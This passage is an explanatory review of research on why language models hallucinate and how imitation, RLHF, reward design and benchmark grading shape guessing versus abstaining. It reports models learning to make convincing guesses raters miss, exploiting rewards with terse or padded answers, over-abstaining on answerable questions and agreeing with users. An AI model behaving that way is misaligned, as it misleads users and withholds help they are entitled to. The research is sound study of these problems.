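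The evidence so far supports the first prediction, though the effect looks modest in realistic data. Kaplan and colleagues trained Qwen 2.5 1.5B on 15,000 examples from the Alpaca dataset. An AI judge's preference for the model's answers rose from 38.8% to 50.5%, while the model's accuracy on held-out facts fell from 82.0% to 79.5%. Gekhman and colleagues also cite an experiment by Lin and others, who fine-tuned a model on text written by a pretrained model and text written by the same pretrained model with access to retrieved documents. The text written with documents contained more new knowledge, and training on it made the fine-tuned model less factual.

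In *Can a Model Catch Its Own Hallucinations for Free?*, Asaria, Salomone and Gandhi (2026) trained each of six small chat models on its own answers, so the demonstrator knew exactly as much as the student. The share of false answers barely changed in four models, rose by about three points in the smallest and fell by about four in another. With one training run per model, differences of that size could easily be noise. The harm from imitation therefore seems to come from the gap in knowledge between demonstrator and student, as the argument claims.

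### Can a model tell what it knows?

Schulman thought that models have the internal signal they need to abstain selectively, at least for simple questions. The main evidence at the time was *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022), a study of Anthropic's language models with up to 52 billion parameters.

In one experiment, researchers gave a model an extra output and trained it to predict, before answering, whether the model would be right. The training labels came from 30 sampled answers to each question. They measured success by AUROC, the chance that a question the model can answer gets a higher score than one it can't. Random scores give 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The largest model reached 0.86 on new trivia questions. Trained only on trivia, it also reached 0.93 on arithmetic, 0.69 on writing Python functions and 0.61 on predicting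 the last word of a passage. Its confidence on these other tasks was often badly calibrated, and usually too low.

A high score on trivia could just mean the extra output had learned which questions are hard for everyone. Kadavath and colleagues tested this with two models of similar ability but different pretraining data. Each model was somewhat better at predicting its own successes than the other's, so part of the signal was specific to each model.

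Newer work finds a usable signal without any such training. Asaria and colleagues averaged the log-probabilities that a model gave to the tokens of its own answer. This average separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC between 0.73 and 0.86 across their six models, the smallest with only a billion parameters.

But what the model says doesn't always reflect the signal. *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026) describes a model that correctly names lignite when asked which coal is brown and fibrous, but says it doesn't know if the same question begins with "Do you know the answer?" On another question, the same model says it doesn't know when asked directly, but invents a detailed answer when asked whether it knows. Further training made its replies consistent in both cases.

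A model can also answer wrongly when it knows the relevant facts. In *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026) wrote descriptions that fitted two similar scientists, then added a detail that ruled one of them out. For example, a prompt might describe a physicist who did not formulate special relativity and offer Fermi and Einstein as the choices. Models from the GPT, Gemini, Claude and DeepSeek families picked the wrong scientist between 2.5% and 37% of the time. In many of these cases, the model answered correctly when asked about the relevant facts separately. The imitation argument doesn't explain these errors, because the model had the knowledge it needed. Schulman also treated wrong guesses as only one type of hallucination. Others come from completing a pattern, as when a model accepts a false premise or builds on its own earlier mistake.

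### Teaching "I don't know" by imitation

Developers can check which demonstrations go beyond a model's knowledge by asking it the questions first and seeing which ones it gets right. Goldberg held that developers "must use RL" because he thought they couldn't tell. Gekhman and colleagues report that the developers of Llama 3 drew on this line of research to keep their instruction-tuning examples consistent with what the model had learned in pretraining.

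Zhang, Diao and colleagues (2023), in *R-Tuning*, used the same check to teach a model to express doubt. They had a base model answer every training question once. If its answer matched the correct one, they added "I am sure" to the demonstration. If not, they added "I am unsure". They then fine-tuned the model on these demonstrations in the ordinary way.

The R-Tuning paper compared its method with standard fine-tuning by ranking each model's answers by confidence and computing average precision, which is high when the correct answers come first. On multiple-choice questions from subjects outside the training data, R-Tuning raised LLaMA-13B's score from 67 to 77. Smaller models usually gained little, and in one test LLaMA-7B's score fell from 78 to 75. On questions with no valid answer, such as those about made-up concepts, R-Tuned models refused to answer between 87% and 99% of the time.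 Models with standard fine-tuning refused at most 35% of the time, even though the prompt told them they could.

The sorting step doesn't require correct answers. In a variant, Zhang and colleagues sampled ten answers to each question and marked the half of the questions with the most varied answers as unsure. This worked about as well as the original method and often better.

Replacing the answers to unknown questions has a larger effect on behaviour. Gekhman and colleagues took a dataset that was half Unknown and changed all the Unknown answers to "I don't know". With the original data, the model answered every test question and got 43.0% right. With the changed data, it answered 58.7% of the questions and got 61.8% of those right. In terms of the shares defined earlier, c fell from 43% to about 36%, while w fell from 57% to about 22%. The model gave roughly seven fewer correct answers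 per hundred questions but 35 fewer false ones, so its abstentions were selective. Long training also no longer made it worse. After 50 passes, its accuracy on the questions it answered was still 61.8%, while the model trained on the original data had dropped to 38.8%.

Asaria and colleagues tried to do the same without knowing any correct answers. They ranked the training questions by the model's confidence in its own answer, replaced the least confident answers with "I'm not sure" and kept the model's own words for the rest. For Llama 3.1 8B, the error rate among attempted answers fell from 44.5% to 16.4%. A version that used correct answers to decide where to abstain reached 14.9%. The difference between the two versions was within the margin of error for all six models.

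After the training, Llama 3.1 8B answered only 38% of the questions, and Qwen3 4B answered just 9%. The original Llama model appears to have answered nearly every question. If it answered all of them, the training removed about 24 correct answers per hundred questions along with 38 false ones. The method also relies on the model's confidence, so it can't catch mistakes the model makes confidently, which Asaria and colleagues identify as its main weakness.

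### What is left for reinforcement learning

Imitation can therefore teach a model when to abstain, so the claim that only reinforcement learning can do this is too strong. Schulman made a more careful claim, which The Decoder reports as saying that imitation can teach a model to express uncertainty or challenge a premise, and reinforcement learning then teaches it when to do so. R-Tuning shows that imitation can also teach some of the "when", provided that someone has already tested what this particular model knows. Contractors who write answers without ever questioning the model can't provide that information, and labels of what it knows will become outdated as the model changes.

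Part of the disagreement is over what counts as reinforcement learning. Goldberg included any method that uses an external scoring function, whatever algorithm updates the model. R-Tuning trains by imitation, but only after the model has answered questions and had its answers graded. On both sides of the argument, information about the model's own attempts makes the difference.

Reinforcement learning has a more practical advantage when answers are long. A biography of a little-known person may contain ten facts that the model can state correctly and five that it can't. Replacing the whole biography with "I don't know" would discard the ten correct facts. A good demonstration would have to leave out only the other five, and Kang and colleagues point out that such tailored answers are expensive to collect. With reinforcement learning, the model generates the biography itself, and training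 only requires a score for the result.

Reinforcement learning can't teach a model to say "I don't know" if the model never says it to begin with. Goldberg suggested teaching the phrase by imitation first and then using rewards to adjust when the model uses it, but warned that either method could make the model decline to answer too often.

The last step of the argument also assumes that invented answers score badly, which happens only if the scorer notices they are invented. Schulman acknowledged that the people who compare answers often lack the information to check them. He said RLHF depends on human approval, or "what's convincing, what sounds right".

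## What the reward pays for: correct answers, admitted ignorance or convincing guesses

Reinforcement learning makes rewarded behavior more common, so its effect on truthfulness depends on the scores given to right answers, wrong answers and abstentions. A model can learn to admit ignorance if wrong answers score lower than "I don't know", and can learn to guess if both score the same.

### When a guess is worth making

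The scoring rule from the earlier 30% example, with 1 point for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −k for a wrong one, gives a general threshold. If the model's best answer has probability p of being right, its expected score is

p − k(1 − p) = (1 + k)p − k

Answering beats abstaining when this is above zero, which means

p > k / (1 + k)

Suppose a correct answer earns one point, abstaining earns zero and a wrong answer loses k points. With k = 0, any answer with some chance of being right is worth giving. With k = 1 the chance must be above 50%, and with k = 3 it must be above 75%. A model with no information about someone's birthday has about a 1 in 365 chance of guessing it, so it should name a date when k = 0 but abstain if a wrong answer loses even a hundredth of a point.

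Only the gaps between the three scores matter, so the rule also works for other scales:

threshold = (score for abstaining − score for wrong) / (score for right − score for wrong)

Kang and colleagues, whose imitation experiments showed that a model's answers to unfamiliar questions follow its training examples, ran a similar test with reinforcement learning. They trained Llama 2 7B twice on the same questions, giving 2 points for a right answer and −3 for a wrong one. In one run abstaining also scored −3, so guessing was the better choice if there was any chance of being right. In the other it scored 0, so answering was better only if the chance of being right was above 60%. Both models did well on familiar questions. As questions became less familiar, the model penalized for abstaining increasingly guessed at random, while the other increasingly abstained. The two runs differed only in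 the reward for abstaining, so this is good evidence that reinforcement learning can push a model toward either guessing or abstaining.

### When the scorer is a person

Suppose a rater in RLHF approves of every answer except those they notice are false, and notices a false answer with probability d. A guess that is right with probability p then wins approval with probability

p + (1 − p)(1 − d) = 1 − d(1 − p)

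Suppose a guess has a 20% chance of being correct (p = 0.2) and an honest "I don't know" gets a reward of 0.5. If the rater notices 30% of false answers (d = 0.3), guessing gets an average reward of 0.76, more than abstaining. If the rater notices 90%, the average falls to 0.28, less than abstaining. The two rewards are equal when d is 0.625. When d is below 0.5, even an answer that is certain to be false gets a higher average reward than abstaining.

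In practice, d varies with the question, the rater's expertise and the time available to check. The same raters could make a model more truthful about capital cities but less truthful about minor eighteenth-century botanists. Tuning can also lower d by making false answers more persuasive, a problem best grouped under deference.

Schulman saw another problem with using rankings. According to The Decoder, he said that a reward model trained on them predicts which of two answers is better but does not effectively indicate how much better or more correct it is. The confidence threshold above which a model should guess depends on those differences. A ranking that puts the right answer first, "I don't know" second and the wrong answer last is compatible with any threshold between 0 and 100%.

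A Bradley–Terry reward model scores a right answer, "I don't know" and a wrong answer on one scale, and the gaps between the scores reflect how consistently raters prefer one to another. Suppose 95% of raters prefer a right answer to "I don't know", but only 60% prefer "I don't know" to a wrong answer, because many miss the error. The gaps are then about 2.9 and 0.4 points, so guessing has the higher expected reward whenever the chance of being right is above about 12%. Training would favour guesses that are wrong seven times out of eight, even though nobody decided that such guesses were acceptable.

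Long answers are even harder to score. Schulman noted that they usually mix true and false statements, that 100 lines of code may contain only one error, and that an answer can mislead without containing anything false. He suggested using other AI models to help, since people were finding it hard to keep up.

### Exams that punish "I don't know"

An answer key solves the rater's problem, but it still encourages guessing if abstaining earns no credit. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), three of whose four authors worked at OpenAI, argues that most tests of language models have this fault. The researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Adam Kalai's birthday, telling it to respond only if it knew, and got three different wrong dates.

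Their argument starts with base models, which they expect to produce falsehoods even if every sentence in the training text is true. The proof links generating statements to classifying them. Imagine a test in which half the items are true statements from the training distribution and half are errors picked at random. Any base model can take this test if we count a statement as "valid" whenever the model gives it a probability above a fixed cut-off. Kalai and colleagues prove that

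share of errors in what the model generates ≥ 2 × (share of test items it misclassifies) − V/E − δ

V/E is the ratio of valid responses to possible errors. For birthdays it is tiny, because each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration, which is the gap between the total probability the model gives to statements above the cut-off and their share in the training distribution. Pretraining tends to make δ small, because a model with a large δ could lower its loss just by rescaling its probabilities. So if nothing in the data helps a base model tell true birthdays from false ones, it will generate false ones.

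For arbitrary facts like these, the bound simplifies: the error rate should be at least about the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training data. If 20% of birthday facts appear only once, a base model should get at least 20% of birthday facts wrong. This reasoning comes from Alan Turing's method for estimating what a sample has missed, in which many items seen only once suggest that many others remain unseen. A calibrated model assigns some probability to those unseen facts but can't distinguish the true versions from the false ones.

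Missing facts are only one source of error in their account. DeepSeek-V3 also miscounted the Ds in "DEEPSEEK", a question that requires no obscure knowledge. DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 spelled the word out letter by letter and got it right.

Hallucination is not inevitable after tuning. A program that has a database of answers and a calculator, and outputs "I don't know" for everything else, never hallucinates. The bound allows this because the program isn't built to match the training distribution, so its δ is large. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, a talk about the paper, Vempala said that post-training could in principle reduce the hallucination rate to zero.

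Kalai and colleagues think hallucination persists because developers optimise models for exams that take no marks off for wrong answers. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined mark answers as right or wrong and give nothing for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses a graded scale, but its instructions suggest that an abstention may score lower than a fair answer containing a hallucination.

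*Why language models hallucinate*, OpenAI's summary of the research, compares two of the company's models on SimpleQA, a set of difficult factual questions. The older o4-mini got 24% right and 75% wrong, and abstained on 1%. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong, and abstained on 52%. The older model is slightly more accurate, but a penalty of 0.05 points per error would put the newer one ahead. With one point added for each correct answer and one deducted for each error, the scores per hundred questions would be −51 for o4-mini and −4 for gpt-5-thinking-mini.

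Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence threshold, t, in each question. The model would be told to answer only if it is more than t confident, and would lose t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer, which is the rule above solved for k. The penalty is 1 point at a threshold of 50%, 3 at 75% and 9 at 90%. They want existing benchmarks to adopt this, since another specialised hallucination test would have little influence alongside dozens of exams that reward guessing. Nature published a version of the paper as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026).

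### Objections to the exam account

The least certain part of the argument is the link between benchmark scoring and training. Kalai and colleagues work out which behaviour maximises a benchmark score, but they don't train a model under different grading schemes and compare the results. OpenAI accepts that evaluations don't directly cause hallucinations. Their effect is indirect, through developers who use scores to choose between training methods. The argument applies more directly to RLVR, where the grader supplies the reward. Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025) point out in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* that the standard reward for short questions is 1 for a right answer and 0 for an error or an expression of uncertainty.

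The account also leaves out the people who rate answers. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) presents it alongside an explanation that attributes hallucination to RLHF rewarding answers people like, including answers that agree with them. Changing how benchmarks treat abstention wouldn't fix that. The same paper describes a proof by Xu and others that no language model can match the truth on every input. This is compatible with the database-and-calculator example, because the proof counts "I don't know" as a failure to match the truth, while the example only rules out false statements.

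Another criticism concerns what counts as a fact. The bound based on facts seen once comes from earlier work by Kalai and Vempala, and *Innovation* (2026) notes that their framework does not define truth separately from the training documents. In that framework, a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates whenever it makes a statement that isn't in Wikipedia, even a true one. The 2025 paper avoids this by defining hallucinations as plausible falsehoods, but it assumes that the training text contains no errors. Kalai and colleagues argue that the errors in real text would only make the problem worse.

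They also acknowledge that right, wrong and "I don't know" are too few categories. "Sometime in autumn" would be a useful answer to the birthday question, but it fits none of the three well. A biography with one false date counts as an error, just like one that is false throughout.

A threshold is useful only if the model can estimate its chance of being right. *Epistemic Observability in Language Models* (2026) asked models from four families how confident they were in their answers, and found higher confidence in fabrications than in correct answers. Stated confidence scored between 0.28 and 0.36 at telling the two apart, where random guessing scores 0.5. This is a problem for any system that relies on asking the model. But reinforcement learning doesn't have to rely on stated confidence, and the previous section described internal signals that separate right answers from wrong ones fairly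 well.

### Can one model follow different thresholds?

In an early attempt to train a model on stated confidence targets, Wu and others put a different target in each prompt and set the penalty to match, but the model hallucinated about as often whatever the target was. He, He and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, reproduced the failure and traced it to the training algorithm.

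The algorithm, GRPO, generates a group of answers to each question. It subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If the group contains only right and wrong answers, this division cancels out the size of the penalty for errors. For example, if a quarter of the answers are right, each right answer gets an adjusted score of 1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58, whether the penalty for an error is 1 point or 9. Most groups contained only one or two kinds of outcome, so the model received very little information about the penalty the researchers had set.

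He and colleagues removed the division. Because large penalties could then destabilise training, they also gradually scaled down the rewards for high targets without changing the thresholds. With this method, Qwen3-4B-Base learned to respond to the target. As t rose from 0.1 to 0.9, abstentions rose from about 19% to 49%, and accuracy on answered questions rose from about 68% to 81%. Per hundred questions, wrong answers fell from roughly 26 to 10 and right answers from roughly 55 to 41.

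That is a large loss of right answers, although a 90% target requires the model to withhold even answers that are 80% likely to be right. The results were better on competition mathematics, where at low targets many wrong answers disappeared while the number of right ones hardly changed.

The method helped much less with obscure facts, where fabrication is most likely. On SimpleQA Verified, the model fell short of the requested accuracy by an average of 38 percentage points, compared with 39 for a model trained on ordinary right-or-wrong rewards. So one model can learn to follow many thresholds, but this one followed them poorly on questions about obscure facts.

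### Rewards for checked facts

Biographies and other long answers contain many claims that have to be scored. Kang and colleagues used FActScore, an automated system that splits a text into separate claims and checks them against retrieved documents. They added 2 points for each true claim and subtracted 3 for each false one, so including a claim raised the expected score only if it was more than 60% likely to be true. Running FActScore on every answer during training would have been too slow, so they trained a reward model to predict its scores.

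A reward model can learn to reward false claims if the high-scoring texts it is trained on contain true facts it can't check. Kang and colleagues trained one copy of a Llama 2 7B reward model on texts by GPT-3.5. Some high-scoring texts contained such facts, so the copy learned to give high scores to unfamiliar claims in general, including false ones. They trained another copy on texts by Llama 2 7B itself, which is mostly wrong when it writes about something unfamiliar, so this copy learned to give unfamiliar claims low scores. Kang and colleagues call it a conservative reward model.

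| Share of facts that were true | Biographies | Plot summaries |
|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 47% | 45% |
| Reinforcement learning, standard reward model | 53% | 54% |
| Reinforcement learning, conservative reward model | 64% | 80% |

The model trained with conservative rewards produced at least as many true facts as the SFT model and far fewer false ones, however unfamiliar the topic. Asked about *Sam and Friends*, the SFT model invented a small yellow dog who lives with a boy named Jimmy. The other model called it a series of short films with puppets, which is close to the truth: it was a television puppet show. The experiment used FActScore both to label the training data and to measure the results, so some of the gain may come from the model fitting FActScore's quirks.

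Chen and colleagues replaced the learned reward model with a direct check against web pages. A larger model, Qwen3-32B, compared each complete answer with retrieved documents and gave a reward of 1 if it found no contradiction and 0 otherwise. They used this reward to train Qwen3-8B, which had already been through full post-training. The share of false claims in long answers fell from 61.9% to 37.5%, and the share of short answers that were wrong fell from 60.6% to 27.6%.

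They also trained the same model with other rewards. When the reward was an AI judge's score for general quality, false claims in long answers rose slightly, to 65.4%. In one example, correcting a factual error raised this judge's score by only 0.1 on a ten-point scale. Such a judge resembles the rater with a low d, because it scores a false answer almost as high as the corrected one.

Rewarding the proportion of claims that the documents supported cut false claims to 40.6%, but the model learned to pad its answers with safe generalities, and its score on AlpacaEval, a test of general helpfulness, fell from 54.7 to 42.2. With the all-or-nothing reward, the score fell only to 53.9. Chen and colleagues also tried two other methods. Training on the model's own most accurate answers barely helped (60.9% false claims), and DPO on pairs of answers that differed in accuracy helped more (53.4%).

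Under the all-or-nothing reward, an abstention earns the same 1 point as a right answer because it contradicts nothing. The confidence threshold for answering is therefore 100%, and answering never beats abstaining. The KL penalty keeps the model from abstaining every time, because equally rewarded responses keep their original relative odds at the optimum.

A reward that scores correct answers and abstentions equally, and wrong answers lower, can still teach a model to abstain more often on questions it is less likely to get right. Suppose the reference model answers a question correctly 50% of the time, answers wrongly 45% of the time and abstains 5% of the time. If training removes the wrong answers and keeps the ratio of correct answers to abstentions fixed, the model will answer correctly about 91% of the time and abstain 9% of the time. If the reference model was right only 1% of the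 time and wrong 94% of the time, the same process gives 17% correct answers and 83% abstentions. This calculation is idealised, since real training has to carry the behaviour over to new questions.

When Chen and colleagues set the penalty strength, β, to 0.001, a model exploited the reward by giving very short, uninformative answers. Raising β to 0.003 prevented this.

### Avoiding errors by saying less

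*Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports more mixed results from a similar experiment without a KL penalty. Short answers earned 1 point if right, 0.1 for a refusal and 0 if wrong, so guessing scored higher on average than refusing whenever the chance of success was above 10%. Long answers earned 1 point only if a checker found support for every claim, and lost up to 0.2 for thin content.

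Even the small reward for refusing greatly reduced wrong answers on hard questions. On SimpleQA, Qwen3-4B's wrong answers fell from 70.6% to 13.0%, and its correct answers fell from 2.7% to 1.8%. This makes sense because the model's chance of being right on most of these questions was well below the 10% threshold. Another model, trained on trivia questions, also learned caution faster than facts. Its error rate dropped within the first 40 steps, and its accuracy rose substantially only after that.

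The headline figures for long answers overstate the improvement. On biographies, the share of Qwen3-4B's answers without a false claim rose from 5% to 44% after training. But an answer with no claims also counts as error-free, and the trained model refused about 30% of the questions.

Multiplying the number of claims by their accuracy gives a better idea of what users gained and lost. True claims per biography rose from about 4.8 to 6.1 and false ones fell from about 11.8 to 1.9, so the model seems to have cut claims selectively. On LongFact, a set of broader questions on which the model was already 90% accurate, false claims fell from about 2.3 to 0.4 per answer, but true claims also fell from about 20 to 14, a loss of roughly three true claims for each false one avoided.

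These figures come from a version in which the checker also received a summary of the model's reasoning. When it received only the final answer, the number of true claims fell on both tests, to about 2.7 per biography and 10.8 per LongFact answer.

Wang and colleagues tried two ways of restoring the lost detail. In one, they rewarded answers that an AI judge rated more informative than the original model's. This did little, perhaps because the judge kept scoring the shorter, more accurate answers higher. In the other, they rewarded the model for making as many claims as before. The model wrote more, but this method produced the lowest accuracy of those they compared.

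### Telling selective abstention from blanket caution

To tell whether abstentions are selective, researchers need to know what the model would have said if it hadn't abstained. Zong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *I-CALM*, find out by asking for a best guess after every abstention. They then calculate

selectivity = (share of would-be wrong answers withheld) − (share of would-be right answers withheld)

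A perfect abstainer scores 1. A model that refuses at random scores about 0, and so does one that refuses everything.

Zong and colleagues used this to compare prompts, without any training. When told to say "I don't know" if uncertain, GPT-5 mini answered only 29% of questions from PopQA, a set of questions about lesser-known people and things. It declined to answer 88% of the questions it would have got wrong, but also 53% of those it would have got right, for a selectivity of 0.35. With a prompt that asked for a confidence level, announced points for each outcome and added principles about honesty, it answered 56% of the questions. It then declined 64% of those it would have got wrong and 19% of those it would have got right, for a selectivity of 0.44. Llama 3 8B answered only 0.2% of the questions when given the plain "I don't know" instruction.

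Chen and colleagues ran a comparable check on their trained model. It abstained on 55% of PopQA questions. Its correct answers fell from about 20% of all questions to 18%, while its wrong answers fell from 71% to 27%. When the prompt required an answer, the model got 20.6% right, compared with 20.2% before training, so it hadn't lost the facts. These figures imply a selectivity of roughly 0.5. For long answers, they counted claims. The average biography went from 30 claims to 13.6, but the number of true claims hardly changed, from 8.8 to 8.6.

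Another approach is to sort the questions before training. Yang, Qiu and colleagues (2025), working at Meta, sampled ten answers to each question and counted it as known if at least seven were right. They then trained the model to abstain on unknown questions and measured how often it refused known ones. On TriviaQA, the refusal rate was 7.9% before this training, 10.0% after SFT, 14.4% after DPO and 17.8% after GRPO. The preference and reinforcement methods caused more over-abstention than imitation did, contrary to what we would expect from Schulman's argument. On PopQA, however, GRPO left the rate almost unchanged. The method also leaves out questions that the model gets right four to six times out of ten, which are the hardest to handle well.

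Even selective abstention may depend on the prompt. Wang and colleagues trained a model on prompts, half of which told it to say "I don't know" when a question had no answer. When they tested it on unanswerable questions without that instruction, it refused none of them. Chen and colleagues also told their model to say "I don't know" when uncertain in the short-answer tests. Their results show that it can abstain selectively when instructed to, but most people don't include that instruction when they ask a chatbot a question.

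## Whether tuned models make things up less often than base models

The direct way to measure how preference tuning affects hallucination is to compare the same model before and after tuning. Few published tests do this, because companies seldom report results for their base models.

In the best-known comparison, from 2022, Ouyang and colleagues gave GPT-3 and InstructGPT prompts of the kind customers submitted, and contractors marked whether each answer contained a hallucination. The closed-domain hallucination rate was 21% for InstructGPT, compared with 41% for GPT-3.

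Some of GPT-3's fabrications came from continuing a text instead of doing the task. One prompt contained a news report on American unemployment and a request for one positive and one negative trend. GPT-3 continued the report, adding new statistics and a quotation from an economist who doesn't appear in the original. It might have avoided this if the prompt had included worked examples. Ouyang and colleagues also acknowledge that their test prompts probably put GPT-3 at a disadvantage, because customers had written them for earlier versions of InstructGPT.

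InstructGPT still made up details. When asked to turn a recipe into a shopping list, it listed a pound of ground beef and eight ounces of mushrooms, although the recipe gave no amounts for either. The contractor who answered the same prompt just listed the ingredients.

### The dispute over SFT

The InstructGPT paper charts hallucination rates for the base GPT-3 models, the SFT models and the RLHF models, and the SFT models have the lowest rates. In a comment on Goldberg's essay in favour of reinforcement learning, eminorhan cited this result and called the arguments for the opposite view "very handwavy and unconvincing".

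Another commenter, tomatopuree, replied that the chart is misleading because it combines three model sizes. As tomatopuree reads the paper's appendix, which separates them, SFT beats InstructGPT on hallucination only at the largest size, 175 billion parameters, and its lead there is smaller than InstructGPT's lead in following instructions and constraints. Tomatopuree also counted failures to follow instructions as hallucinations.

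That last step doesn't work, because a model that writes three paragraphs when asked for two has ignored an instruction but hasn't stated anything false. The breakdown by size narrows eminorhan's claim about hallucination without refuting it. SFT had no general advantage over RLHF, but it did have one at the size of the full InstructGPT model, the model people usually have in mind when they cite the paper.

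The size of that advantage is uncertain. Summarising, extracting information and answering questions from a text accounted for less than 9% of a sample of customers' prompts, and Ouyang and colleagues had so little data that they combined the model sizes. The chart does show that training on contractors' demonstrations alone made GPT-3 hallucinate less on these tasks, so RLHF can't explain all of the fall from 41% to 21%.

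None of this contradicts Goldberg, whose argument leaves out tasks with a supplied text.

### Questions about common myths

OpenAI tested answers from memory with TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions about things people often get wrong, such as whether coughing can stop a heart attack. Each prompt began with six example questions and answers so that GPT-3 would continue with an answer. Other models, trained as judges, classified each answer by whether it was true and whether it was informative. A reply such as "I have no comment" counts as true but uninformative.

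Ouyang and colleagues report the share of true answers and the share that were both true and informative, which is enough to work out the rest. These are the results for the 175-billion-parameter models:

| Model | True and informative | True but uninformative | False |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 25% | 3% | 72% |
| SFT | 27% | 24% | 49% |
| RLHF without the pretraining mix | 75% | 0% | 25% |
| RLHF with the pretraining mix (InstructGPT) | 69% | 2% | 29% |

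SFT removed about a third of the false answers but replaced nearly all of those with uninformative ones. RLHF then removed many more and replaced them with useful answers. This is some of the best evidence for the truthfulness account, because the base model had worked examples and still did far worse. It doesn't fit the account perfectly, though, because SFT also reduced false answers.

The gain from RLHF also grew with model size. InstructGPT's lead over GPT-3 in true and informative answers was 9 percentage points at 1.3 billion parameters, 28 at 6 billion and 44 at 175 billion. Ouyang and colleagues call the gains in human ratings "small but significant", though they say elsewhere that InstructGPT gives true and informative answers about twice as often as GPT-3. In the human ratings, the smallest InstructGPT model did slightly worse than GPT-3 of the same size.

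Changing the prompt can reverse the models' ranking. When the researchers kept the six examples and added an instruction to reply "I have no comment" unless completely certain, the SFT model's false answers fell to 15%, while InstructGPT's rose from 29% to 39%. The RLHF model without the pretraining mix gave false answers 6% of the time. Since the two RLHF models differ mainly in that mix, the mix is a more likely cause of InstructGPT's high rate than RLHF itself.

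OpenAI found a similar improvement in GPT-4 on a multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA. According to the *GPT-4 Technical Report*, the base model was only slightly better than GPT-3.5, and the model after RLHF was much better. The tuned model correctly rejected the saying that you can't teach an old dog new tricks. But when asked about a rock singer named Elvis who was the son of an actor, it chose Presley instead of the correct answer, Perkins.

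OpenAI didn't check whether its RLHF data contained TruthfulQA questions, so some of the gain could be memorisation. The company also describes everything after pretraining as RLHF, so outsiders can't tell how much of the improvement came from demonstrations. Although the tuned model scored higher on truthfulness than the base model, it was less well calibrated.

### The same benchmark, with the opposite result

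Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju (2024), in *More RLHF, More Trust?*, tested each stage separately on four open models, Llama 7B and three Pythia models of 1.4 to 6.9 billion parameters. They used about 100,000 pairs of replies to users from Anthropic's public Helpful and Harmless dataset, in which people had chosen the better reply in each pair. They first trained each model to imitate the preferred replies, then trained one copy of the resulting model with PPO and another with DPO.

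"More RLHF, More Trust?" measured truthfulness by having the models pick the correct answer to each TruthfulQA question from four or five options. Accuracy fell by 25% on average across the four models and both preference-tuning methods, and SFT caused most of the fall. The 25% is probably relative, like the paper's 150% rise in stereotyping, so a model that scored 40% before tuning would score about 30% afterward. Random guessing would score between 20% and 25%.

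The SFT result is what Schulman's argument predicts, because the models were trained to imitate replies written by a language model whose knowledge differed from theirs. But by the same argument, preference tuning should then have undone the damage caused by SFT, and it didn't.

Li and colleagues expect the same trends in larger models, but the InstructGPT results by size and the improvement in GPT-4 suggest otherwise. Those models differed from Pythia and Llama in training data as well as size, however, so training a much larger model on the same data would be a more convincing test.

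### Why the comparisons disagree

The InstructGPT paper's results appear to conflict because its tests measure different types of hallucination. The largest SFT model could beat InstructGPT on summaries and similar tasks because imitation can teach a model to stick to a supplied text, where the answer is there to be copied. The same model could still trail far behind InstructGPT on TruthfulQA, since imitation can't teach a model to recognise a myth if nothing in the demonstrations bears on it.

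The answer format matters too. In a free answer, a model can avoid a falsehood by saying nothing useful, as OpenAI's SFT model did on about a quarter of the questions. Multiple choice removes that option and tests only whether the model chooses the truth over a tempting falsehood. A model that had learned to be evasive could therefore look more truthful in free answers and no better on multiple choice. But format can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-4 improved on multiple choice while the smaller open models got worse.

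A larger difference is probably in what the preference data rewarded. OpenAI screened its contractors and told them to consider truthfulness, although during training they were to put helpfulness first when the two conflicted. Li and colleagues point out that popular public datasets don't include truthfulness as a criterion. Their reward model had 6 billion parameters, like OpenAI's, and predicted people's choices about as well (69% of the time), so the preferences themselves were more likely the problem. They suspect that training on the helpfulness half of the data made models more likely to agree with whatever a user claimed.

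TruthfulQA also suits human feedback unusually well because it tests common myths. Corrections to these myths are easy to find, so raters have a good chance of noticing a false answer. They are less likely to notice false claims about obscure subjects, and none of these before-and-after comparisons measures how often a model makes up such claims.

### Models trained to reason

Another kind of reinforcement learning, which trains models to write out long chains of reasoning, may increase hallucination. *The Hallucination Dilemma* (Li and Ng, 2025) paired six chat models with six reasoning models, including DeepSeek-V3 with DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct with QwQ-32B. All twelve were tested on TruthfulQA, its Chinese counterpart HalluQA, and a part of HaluEval that asks which of two answers is correct. The reasoning models hallucinated considerably more on all three.

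Li and Ng then examined 200 HaluEval questions that DeepSeek-V3 answered correctly but R1 did not. Most of R1's mistakes came from a wrong step in the reasoning. They blame a reward that depends only on the final answer, usually 1 if it is right and 0 if it isn't, and so doesn't penalize false statements along the way.

They also show mathematically why such a reward gives little guidance on hard questions. If the model has probability p of answering correctly, the variance of each update, relative to the square of its average, is

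(1 − p) / p

A model gives one wrong answer for every right one when it is right half the time, and 99 when it is right once in a hundred attempts. If it always gives the same wrong answer, the reward is always zero, so training has no signal to change that answer.

The mathematics explains why training might fail to correct an error, but not why a model would start making new ones. A better explanation may be that this reward, like the exams that Kalai and colleagues criticise, gives no credit for abstaining. Li and Ng reduced hallucination by also rewarding each reasoning step that agreed with the evidence and penalising each one that contradicted it.

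None of this is evidence about preference tuning. The comparison group consisted of chat models, not base models. R1 and QwQ had been through large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning, mainly RLVR. DeepSeek made the other four reasoning models by distillation, which means fine-tuning a smaller model on a larger one's output, and used neither RLVR nor RLHF at this stage. Distillation of this kind is SFT, so most of the pairs fit Schulman's warning about imitation at least as well as a warning about reinforcement learning.

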